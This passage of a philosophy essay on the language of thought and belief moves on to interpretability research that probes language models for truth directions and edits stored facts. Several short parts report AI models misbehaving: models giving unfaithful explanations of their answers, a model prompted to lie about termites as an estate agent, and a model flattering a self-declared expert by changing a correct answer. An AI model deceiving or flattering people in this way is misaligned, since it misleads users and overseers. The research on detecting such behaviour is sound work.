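Smolensky could accept this, since the multiplication scheme uses the same numbers for John wherever he appears. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had often tried to give their networks structured representations, and concluded that such structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. The two sides still disagreed about whether a mind needs its symbols built in or can acquire something that does the same job.

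### Networks that learned to recombine

For three decades the question was hard to answer, because neural networks tended to be bad at combining familiar parts in new ways. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a network could learn to do this about as well as people.

They first tested 25 people on an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "fep" presumably means "three times". Someone who has also learned that "zup" means a yellow circle can work out "zup fep" without having seen it. Participants studied 14 examples and then interpreted ten new phrases, some much longer than these. They gave exactly the right sequence about 81 per cent of the time.

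The network was a small transformer, the kind that language models use, and had no component designed to handle symbols. Lake and Baroni trained it on about 100,000 small puzzles of this sort. Each came with a different grammar, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising what "fep" meant. It had to learn to work out a word's meaning from a few examples and then use the word in new places. When they sampled its answers to the puzzle that the people had solved, about 82 per cent were right. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as the people, such as translating each word as one circle, in order.

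The resemblance is less impressive than it looks from the figures. Lake and Baroni had put typical human errors into the training examples, so the network had been taught to make them. It also failed on other tests that required longer outputs than any in its training. A person who understands "three times" can apply it to a phrase of any length, at least with pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn took the fact that people do better with such aids as a sign that they know more of their language than their memory lets them use.

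Language models learn from ordinary text, without training puzzles of this kind, and easily handle sentences in which John and the girl swap places. But their recall can be unsystematic. Also in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Fodor would not have been troubled by a person who did this, since most people find the alphabet much harder to recite backwards. Systematicity concerns which thoughts someone can have, and GPT-4 could understand both questions. But the result suggests that the model had not simply stored a sentence relating the two people, which it could search from either end.

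In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues studied what happens inside language models when they recombine parts successfully. The models completed patterns of nonsense words in which, say, the third word repeats the first. Nobody had designed the models' components to handle variables, but the researchers found that some in the early layers turned the particular words into something like the variables in "A B A". Components in the middle layers predicted which variable came next, and later ones looked up the word it stood for. When the researchers copied this inner activity from one pattern into another, the model's answer changed accordingly.

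Fodor could reply that these models are systematic to the extent that they have come to implement a symbol system, which is the second horn of his dilemma. That may well be right for some tasks, but it is no longer a strong objection, because the models learned the symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the mind's basic architecture must make systematic thought inevitable. Lake and Baroni's network has the same architecture before and after training, but is systematic only afterwards. If experience or natural selection trained human brains in a comparable way, people would be systematic without starting out with an inner language.

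The conclusion that a systematic thinker needs representations with reusable parts still stands. Dennett might resist even this by saying that systematicity comes from how we ascribe thoughts. If a man couldn't understand the idea that Mary loves John, we would hesitate to credit him with the thought that John loves Mary, so it is no surprise that everyone we credit with one thought can have the other. This explains why we find no exceptions, but not how anyone meets our standard for crediting thoughts, which is hard to explain without reusable parts.

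The parts needn't make up a sentence, however. Any map that can show the church north of the pub can also show the pub north of the church.

### Six marks of a language of thought

In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum argued that researchers could look for a language of thought more directly. They listed six properties that sentences have and that many other representations lack:

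| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | The representation has separate parts | BEER can be replaced by MILK while the rest stays the same |
| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same whatever role it plays | JOHN is the same symbol as lover and as loved |
| Predicate-argument structure | The representation applies a property or relation to something | COLD applies to the beer |
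| Logical operators | There are symbols for words like "not", "or" and "if" | The beer is in the fridge *or* the cellar |
| Inferential promiscuity | Many kinds of reasoning can use the representation | The same thought helps in planning a party and in blaming a roommate |
| Abstract content | What it represents isn't tied to one way of looking or sounding | BEER covers a bottle, a full glass and the word on a list |

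A representation can have some of these six properties without the others. A map, for instance, has separate parts but no good way to represent "or". Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues argue that the six nevertheless tend to occur together in perception, in infants, in animals and in adult reasoning, and that a language of thought would explain why.

One of the experiments they find persuasive tests whether people apply a rule of logic without noticing. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". They then flashed a 3 too briefly for most people to see, and asked whether a second number was odd or even. People answered faster when the second number was 8. An unseen 8 did not make them answer faster when the second number was 3. This is the pattern we would expect if they were following the rule "if P then Q; P; so Q".

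The experimenters also considered whether people had merely come to associate 3 with 8. Sentences that ordered two numbers in some other way, such as by saying that one came before the other, had no such effect, so the word "if" seems to have mattered. The effect was also missing for "or". When people were told that there was one number or another, and then shown, too briefly to notice, that it wasn't the first, they were no faster with the second. Someone who finds the fridge empty and goes to the cellar makes the same inference, and Fodor's example of a machine following the shapes of symbols would suggest that it should be just as easy as the one with "if". People can plainly make the inference when they think about it. The experiment therefore supports automatic, rule-like reasoning with "if", but not the idea that the mind contains a whole system of logic that runs by itself.

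Some evidence for a mental "or" comes from infants. In 2018 Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months animated films of two toys whose tops looked alike. A screen hid both toys, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top was visible. When one toy then appeared from behind the screen, an infant could conclude that the other was in the cup. Infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the cup turned out to contain the wrong toy. Their pupils also widened when they could first draw the conclusion, which suggests that they were working it out before they saw the result.

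Infants of 12 months can say a few words at most, so if they were reasoning with "or", they weren't doing it in English. It is less clear that they were reasoning with "or" at all. An infant might guess which toy is in the cup and change her mind when she sees that toy elsewhere. She would need to represent each toy and its location, perhaps with a simple map that she keeps up to date, but she wouldn't need a symbol for "or". Both experiments give strong evidence for inner representations but weaker evidence for inner sentences.

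### What happens to statements people read while distracted

These experiments concern reasoning in general. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that psychologists have discovered laws about belief in particular, which nobody could have guessed from the ordinary stereotype of a believer. They think these laws would have no explanation if a belief were only a pattern of dispositions.

One proposed law concerns how beliefs begin. Descartes held something like the intuitive view that a person first understands a statement and then decides whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert reasoned that if Spinoza was right, people too busy to take that step would end up believing things they knew to be false.

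In 1993 Gilbert and two colleagues asked people to read reports of two robberies and recommend prison sentences. They told them that the statements in red were false. In one version the false statements made the crime sound worse, and in the other they made it sound less serious. Some readers also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers moving across the screen. The average sentences, in years, were roughly as follows:

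| | False statements made the crime worse | False statements made it less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Undistracted readers | 7 | 6 |
| Distracted readers | 11 | 6 |

Distracted readers seem to have punished a robber partly for things they had been told he didn't do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people form beliefs automatically, before endorsing them. This fits the idea of a belief box fairly well, since the readers seem to have stored a false sentence in the box and then failed to remove it.

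A simpler explanation is that a distracted reader may have remembered that the robber threatened the clerk but forgotten that the words were red. She would then make the same mistake whether or not she had believed the statement at first. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues showed that the effect depends on the statement. Learning that someone does not walk barefoot to work tells a reader almost nothing, so she may not bother to remember it, whereas learning that he does not own a television tells her something interesting about him. With statements of the second kind, distraction did not make people more likely to treat false statements as true. If understanding always brought belief with it, distraction should have had that effect with both kinds.

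Either way, the readers retained something with the content of a particular sentence, and it affected a later decision, which is good evidence for stored representations. As with the card sorters, a dispositionalist can describe this result more easily than explain it.

### Lying for a dollar

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give more weight to experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their beliefs conflict. In the classic study, from 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tasks such as turning pegs a quarter of a turn at a time. They then asked some of them to tell the next participant that it had been fun. Half of these received $1 for the lie and half received $20. Afterwards everyone rated how enjoyable the tasks had really been, from −5 to +5:

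| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

The smaller reward left people with fonder memories of the tasks, the opposite of what one might have expected. Festinger explained that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but those who got $1 had lied for almost nothing, which was hard to square with their belief that they were decent people. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the tasks had been quite enjoyable, so that they hadn't really lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that only inner states that can conflict and act on one another would behave this way.

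In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported an attempt to repeat the effect with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after being told that they were free to refuse, and others had to write it. The theory predicts that those who felt free should change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that they had no choice. But the two groups did not differ significantly. Both moved towards the position they had defended, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, but merely having thought of arguments for it could explain that.

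Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experiments in which people rank a dozen items, such as albums, and then choose between two that they ranked close together. When they rank the items again, they tend to rank the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. This happens even in patients with amnesia who can't remember choosing, which seems to show that people adjust their beliefs unconsciously.

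But some of this change would appear even if everyone's preferences stayed the same, as Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010. Suppose a woman slightly prefers one album to another but carelessly ranks them the wrong way round at first. When she has to choose, she will probably take the one she prefers, and she will probably rank it higher the next time. Her choice would not have caused its rise. Since this explanation doesn't require her to remember anything, it applies equally to patients with amnesia. Later experiments that ruled out this explanation still found an effect of choice, so the law may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the older studies.

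Firmer evidence for stored beliefs comes from people who hold inconsistent ones. Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner (2000) asked experienced bush-fire commanders to predict where fires would spread when a light wind was blowing down a slope. Wind pushes a fire along, but fire also tends to spread uphill. When told they had to bring a fire under control, the commanders mostly expected it to go with the wind. When told that an identical fire was a back burn, which firefighters light to use up fuel, the same commanders mostly expected it to go uphill against the wind.

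The commanders based both predictions on long experience, and they weren't ignorant or careless. They seem to have learned about the two kinds of fire separately and never compared what they knew. We would expect this if people store beliefs in separate fragments, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest, but it doesn't show what a fragment contains. Each might contain sentences about wind and slope, or habits for reading a landscape, which the commanders could only partly put into words.

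### From representations to beliefs

Fodor wanted such evidence to vindicate folk psychology, but it can do so only if it concerns the things people call beliefs. He assumed that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, looked for evidence of this in research on how people ascribe beliefs and explain behaviour, and found none.

Psychologists have shown that by about the age of four, most children can predict what someone with a false belief will do. If a child sees a boy's chocolate moved while he is out of the room, she will say that he will look for it where he left it. To get this right, she has to keep track of what the boy has seen and what he is likely to do. The test doesn't show whether she also thinks something inside him will make him look there.

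Many psychologists assume that when we explain an action by a belief, we are saying that something inside the person caused it, and they cite an argument of Davidson's. A man may believe that a drink in the fridge is both filling and tasty, but go to the fridge only because he believes it is filling. Davidson thought that "because" could mark this difference only if one belief, or some event connected with it, had actually produced the action. Curry replies with a distinction he finds in Ryle. "The glass broke because a stone hit it" names an event that produced the break, while "The glass broke because it was brittle" says what sort of glass it was. Likewise, if the man went hungrily to the fridge and would have settled for a sandwich, then he went because he believed the drink was filling, and we can say so without any view about what went on in his head.

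Curry grants that he has not shown that people *don't* think of beliefs as inner causes, but he argues that philosophers on both sides, Churchland as much as Fodor, have assumed without evidence that they do. If he is right, discovering whether inner sentences exist would not settle whether folk psychology is true. This helps Dennett more than Fodor. But it does not affect the evidence about distracted readers and reasoning infants, which concerns how minds work rather than how people imagine them.

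Even if people do have structured representations, it does not follow that they have one for each belief. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, describes three people in a café who all believe that there is hot coffee in a mug. Mo, who made it, represents it as a French roast at 196°F in a piece of local pottery. Delia, who ordered it, thinks of it as the dark roast she likes. Her three-year-old son Roger uses "mug" for anything one can drink from and has only a rough idea of "hot". Anyone would say that all three believe the same thing, though their representations are quite different.

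Fodor has a partial answer. On his theory a symbol's meaning depends on its link to the world, so Mo and Delia can both have a symbol that means coffee, even though Mo knows more about it. But the theory has a problem with Roger, whose symbol MUG responds to glasses and cups as reliably as to mugs. The symbol should therefore mean *drinking vessel*, and Roger should not share his mother's belief. We ignore this difference when we ascribe beliefs in everyday life, because all that matters here is whether he will keep his hands away.

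Curry also argues that one belief can depend on many representations. His example is his own belief that he can help himself to a certain brand of coffee from a university lounge on weekday mornings. To believe this, he needs some way of representing the coffee, the company that makes it, weekday mornings, permission, the fact that it is free, and the route to the lounge. He doubts that anything in his mind ties these representations together into a single state.

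Fodor and Pylyshyn would reply that a language of thought ties things together, because the symbols for coffee, permission and weekday mornings can be parts of one inner sentence, just as the words are parts of one English sentence. This is a good reply for the moment when Curry is actually thinking the thought. But systematicity concerns which thoughts people can put together, and it doesn't show that a thought stays together after they stop thinking it. Between thoughts, the mind may keep only the separate symbols, which it can combine in different ways.

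The evidence about stored beliefs doesn't close this gap either. The readers of the crime reports had read a particular sentence a few minutes earlier, so they are the people most likely to have stored something structured like a sentence. The fire commanders had built up their expectations over years, and nothing in the results suggests a separate representation for each one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect that the states psychologists discover will often match everyday ascriptions poorly, which they regard as a limitation of everyday ascription. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko is more sceptical. Curry quotes his *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), which says that realism about belief "does not have adequate empirical support" and that it is safer to bet against it.

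Posłajko's bet is reasonable if realism requires a separate stored item for each belief that people ascribe. To show that Fodor is right, a researcher would have to remove a single belief, such as Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed, without changing the others. No experiment on human memory has come close to this, because psychologists can change a person's beliefs only by telling or showing her something, which may affect a great deal else.

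## The search for beliefs inside language models

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while it processes a sentence, change some of those numbers partway through, and rewrite the connections that training produced. Psychologists cannot do these things to a person, so if each belief has its own internal structure, a language model is a good place to look for one.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then changes these lists, each layer drawing on the earlier tokens and on the weights, the connection strengths learned in training. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every token that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The weights normally stay the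 same from one conversation to the next, but the lists, which are called activations, differ for every text.

Some critics think this description already rules out beliefs, because all the system does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the critics confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things because this helped them do so. A model might likewise track the truth because this improves its predictions, though whether any model does so is an empirical question.

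### From concepts to a log of thoughts

Much of the research looks for concepts. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to texts and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. They found millions of such patterns, including ones for just over half of London's 32 boroughs.

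In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that a list of the concepts active in a model is not enough to show what the model believes or wants. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a model that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal. Chalmers therefore wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, and he calls this project propositional interpretability.

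Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a record of a system's attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log would list the goal of winning the game, then a judgment, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record which attitudes were reasons for others and what mechanism produced each one. No log could be complete if a system that believes P also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers suggests that the log could instead contain only the judgments active at the time, or answer queries about particular propositions.

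He places these active judgments in a network's activations and its lasting beliefs in its weights. This matches the difference between Kai's passing thought about snails and the belief that Kai held all week. However, if someone tells a model at the start of a conversation that the beer is in the cellar, the model can rely on that information many pages later without any change to its weights. It keeps the information in the activations for the earlier text and loses it when the conversation ends.

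Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a ready-made thought log. Chalmers warns that such reasoning is often unfaithful. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave false explanations of their answers. (A person's account of why she did something can be wrong in the same way.)

Chalmers notes that most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both. A state may represent cats because cats typically cause it (information) or because it makes the system behave in ways related to cats (use). Fodor's theory of meaning relies on information and Dennett's on use. Researchers test for information by reading a model's activations and for use by changing them.

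### Four tests and a probe

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether a state inside a model is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

| Test | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It respects logic and survives rephrasing | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
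| Uniformity | The same kind of state marks truth whatever the subject | It works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it in deciding what to output | Researchers reverse it and the output stays the same |

A state can meet each requirement more or less fully. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that many theories of belief do not require uniformity, and they include it partly because a different code for every subject would be of little use to researchers. Fodor has a better reason to accept uniformity, because he holds that believing is a single relation to inner sentences. He should therefore expect a belief about cities and a belief about numbers to have something in common inside the head.

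Economists can find out what a person believes by offering her bets, but a language model has no use for the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that the behaviour of models was too limited to reveal their beliefs, which was more plausible in 2024 than it is now that models carry out long tasks with tools. (Friedman and Duede argue for starting with behaviour.)

The usual instrument for looking inside is a probe, a small classifier that receives a model's activations but not the text. To build one, a researcher feeds the model hundreds of statements that she knows to be true or false and records the activations at the last token of each. If *h* is the list for one statement and *m* the average over all of them, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true is

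*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *m*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the list *w* until the estimates fit the labels. Researchers call *w* a truth direction because it points from false statements towards true ones.

Suppose activations are lists of only three numbers, the average *m* is (0.5, 1.0, −0.2), and training has produced *w* = (2, −1, 0.8). The model reads "The city of Paris is in France" and its activations are (1.5, 0.4, 0.3). Subtracting the average leaves (1.0, −0.6, 0.5). The total is 2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95, so the probe classifies the statement as true. If "The city of Paris is in Japan" gave (−0.3, 1.2, −0.7), the total would be −2.2 and the estimate about 0.10. In a real model of modest size, each list has 4,096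 numbers.

Researchers often score a probe by how likely it is to rank a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

### The Othello board

An early success came from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it captures at least one of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves. The lists did not describe the board, but the model learned to continue them with legal moves almost every time.

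They then trained probes on its activations and found that the probes could identify which squares were empty, black or white. To see whether the model used this information, they changed its activations so that the probe's output for one square changed, for example from black to white. The model then made moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers thinks this is stronger evidence than a probe alone that the model has an attitude about the board.

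A sceptic might suspect that the model had memorised games, like Block's machine with its table of conversations. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) says that many disputes about language models turn on whether they process representations or only look up memorised patterns, with some randomness added. He argues that look-up cannot explain everything they do. Othello has four possible first moves, and Li and colleagues trained one model without any games that began with one of these moves, which left out nearly a quarter of all possible games. When they tested the model on the omitted games, which a table of memorised training games would not have contained, only about 0.02 per cent of its moves were illegal.

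According to Yetman, a state represents something if it meets four conditions. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must be able to exploit this information. Exploiting it must enable the system to behave reliably in ways that concern the thing, and the state must play a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink available where the map was printed. Someone who finds her way with the map relies only on the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. The Othello model's record of a square seems to meet all four conditions.

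The model's record of the board is more like a map than a set of sentences, though each square is a separate part that researchers can change. The model apparently sorted the discs into "mine" and "theirs", not into black and white as the researchers had first assumed. Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe to tell black from white, but Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a simple one could tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. Saying that the model believed there was a black disc on e4 would therefore have translated its record into different terms.

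### Trouble with "not"

In Othello, the only facts are about the board, and researchers know exactly what is on it. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) were more ambitious and trained probes to recognise true statements on many subjects. The probes were good at telling true statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" from false ones such as "Penguins can fly". But Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the collection contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had also trained on some other negated sentences.

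The probes had presumably picked up something that correlated with truth in the original statements, such as the close association between Paris and France, which remains in the false sentence "Paris is not in France". Adding negations exposes this problem, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and most such statements are also widely accepted and easy to check online.

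Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They presented each statement together with its opposite and looked for a direction that gave the two consistent probabilities. If *p* and *q* are the probe's estimates for a statement and its negation, training minimises

(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half. But properties other than truth also divide statements from their negations. Most Westerners believe that Paris is in France and reject the negation, so a probe that tracked popular opinion would also score perfectly. The method also proved fragile in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests. It is therefore worth requiring both accuracy and coherence, since a probe trained for only one of them may find something other than truth.

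Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, first looked for the activations that affect whether a model labels a statement true. They gave the model two statements with the correct labels, "TRUE" and "FALSE", followed by an unlabelled statement that Chicago is in Canada. They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the last statement true. Then they copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one list at a time, and measured how far each list moved the answer towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations affected the answer. The first was at the city's name, and the second was at the very end, where the model was about to answer. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model could have combined the city, the country and the relation between them.

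Researchers found that true and false statements formed separate clusters in a language model's activations. They computed a truth direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Probes trained on one subject often worked on others, and they transferred better when trained on both plain and negated statements.

They also showed that the model was not just separating likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model they studied assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, even though that makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89, so a probe that tracked probability would have misclassified most of these statements.

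### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark had shown that it helped to train on negations, but it remained unclear whether a model had one truth direction or several. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions accounted for most of the difference between true and false statements. One of them, *g*, points from false to true in every case. The other, *s*, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

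*h* ≈ *m* + *tg* + *tns*

where *m* is the average for statements of that kind. The four possible cases are:

| Statement | *t* | *n* | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | *g* + *s* |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −*g* − *s* |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | *g* − *s* |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −*g* + *s* |

This explains why the early probes failed. A probe that has seen only plain statements will learn the direction *g* + *s*, because that is what separates the true ones from the false ones. For a true negated statement it will compute

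(*g* + *s*) · (*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|²

For a false one, it computes the same number with the opposite sign. So the probe classifies negations correctly if *g* is longer than *s*, gets them backwards if *s* is longer, and does no better than chance if the two are equally long.

All three outcomes can occur at different layers of a single model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined all 32 layers of a model. At layer 7, *s* accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and *g* for only about 10 per cent. In nearby layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities misclassified almost all of their negations. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, the two directions were about equally important. By the middle layers, *g* was the more important direction, and the probe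 classified negations well.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern was a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth. This seems right, and it makes the early failures less damaging. To know whether "Paris is not in France" is true, a reader must first recall where Paris is and then apply the "not". A probe applied too early in the processing may detect the first step without the second.

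### How far one direction reaches

Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements and then tested it on lies. In one scenario, the model played an estate agent who is under pressure to sell a house with termites and assures the buyer that there are none. The model was sometimes given a reason to lie and sometimes not. The probe correctly sorted about 94 per cent of the clear lies and clear truths, but there were only 104 of these replies. The probe also received the model's activations for the whole exchange, including the instruction that mentioned the termites.

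*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), by Yuntai Bao and colleagues, reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. The directions Bao's team found carried over well to logical variations on a statement, but less well to difficult question-and-answer tests.

Poulis and colleagues tried to find out why by testing probes on statements that were harder to check but required no more knowledge. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on combinations of two such facts. But it failed on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on sums with one operation also did badly on sums with two or three.

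Some of these failures may not count against beliefs. A person who knows where all five cities are has no belief about the count until she has counted. Similarly, someone who knows the rule for divisibility by 3 may have no belief about whether 112 is divisible by 3 until she has added its digits. A model that has not counted by the time it reaches the full stop may have no judgment for the probe to find. But this cannot explain all the failures, because a probe trained on statements about five cities scored 0.82 on other five-city statements, while one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on five-city statements. The model had evidently computed something about the longer lists that the direction learned from the shorter ones did not detect.

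The wording around a statement matters too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. This seems to count against uniformity, since adding the question doesn't change whether a statement is true. But part of the change may arise because a model does something different when it has to judge a statement than when it only reads one.

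In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to compare probes by angle alone. In the model they studied, each activation was a list of 8,192 numbers, but the activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can point in different directions overall and still agree along those few. When Ying and colleagues corrected for this, the similarity of two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would do on the other's statements.

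The researchers tested five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic, ethics and fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than guessing on two kinds of lying. In one, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer when the user claimed to be an expert and preferred a different one. In the other, the instructions asked for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as a lie.

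Neither case is a clear failure to detect what the model believes. A student who changes her answer after a mathematician disagrees may be flattering him, or he may have convinced her. If he convinced her, her new answer isn't a lie, and a probe that detects beliefs should not classify it as one. In the second case, a probe for truth alone should score close to 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe for honesty should score close to 1. A score near 0.5 means that the probe reliably tracked neither truth nor honesty.

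A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth, others that work for only one, and others in between. So a probe's failure to generalise doesn't prove that there is no general direction, since the probe may have learned a mixture of general and narrow ones. Nor does a probe's success on every kind prove that there is a general direction, because the probe might be adding up several narrow directions that the model never combines. To find out which directions the model relies on, researchers have to intervene on its activations.

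### Reading a state and using it

A language model's activations can carry information about whether a statement is true even if no later layer uses that information, just as a map of Toronto carries information about the ink it is printed in. If half of a set of statements are true, someone who knows nothing else is uncertain by 1 bit about each. A probe that is right 94 per cent of the time, with errors spread evenly between true and false statements, leaves about 0.33 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.67 bits of information about each statement's truth.

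Marks and Tegmark therefore moved activations along their truth direction while the model was judging statements. They report that this made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions found by subtracting averages had more effect than those from other kinds of probe, although the probes were about equally accurate. This is good evidence that the model used the direction when judging whether statements were true.

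People use their beliefs for many purposes, including giving practical advice. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella when it is raining. Researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was using that internal state to give advice. Fodor would want evidence of this kind, because he thought that the belief that there is beer in the fridge combines with a desire for beer to make someone go to the fridge. Herrmann and Levinstein say that nobody has yet thoroughly tested whether models use such states across different tasks.

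Ying and colleagues moved a model's activations along various truth directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured how probable the correct answer was relative to a wrong one of the same type. On average, the narrow directions raised the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer had been ten times as probable as the wrong one, it would become about 10.5 times as probable with the narrow directions and 9.3 times with the general one.

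These effects are small and rarely changed which answer the model preferred. They also count against the idea that the model relies everywhere on a single internal mark of truth, because the general direction, which best met the requirement of uniformity, did worse on use than most of the narrow ones. The test wasn't entirely fair to the general direction, since Ying and colleagues had extracted it partly from cases of flattery and then tried it only on factual questions. A narrow direction extracted from flattery alone did even more harm.

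### Changing one fact

Truth directions concern how a model responds to a statement it is given. Its lasting beliefs, if Chalmers is right, are in its weights, and researchers have tried to change these beliefs one at a time. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where a model stores a particular fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location. They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece. Restoring a few activations in the middle layers did the most to bring the answer back.

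They then edited the weights there. They treated one table of weights, *W*, as a memory that takes in a list *k*, standing for the Eiffel Tower, and puts out a list *Wk*, which contains what the model has stored about it. They computed a new output *v* that would lead the model to say "Rome", and replaced *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*)

Here *u*ᵀ*k* is a single number that measures how closely *k* matches another list, *u*. When the input is *k*, the fraction cancels and the output is *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. Meng and colleagues chose *u* so that most other inputs would hardly match it, which leaves their outputs almost unchanged.

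The edited model generates text that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and even advice to fly there to see it. This looks like the kind of change that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought impossible in Network A. It also resembles removing Clouseau's belief about the hotel while leaving his belief about the train alone.

But such an edit changes fewer of a model's answers than a new belief should. As Chalmers reports, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not name it when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". Edits can also depend on particular words, so that a model treats "cheese" and "fromage" separately. In 2023 two groups, led by Zexuan Zhong and Roi Cohen, tested what follows from an edited fact. Someone who comes to believe that a country has a new prime minister, for example, should also change her answer about who is married to its prime minister. Edited models usually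 repeated the new fact correctly but often failed to draw such conclusions.

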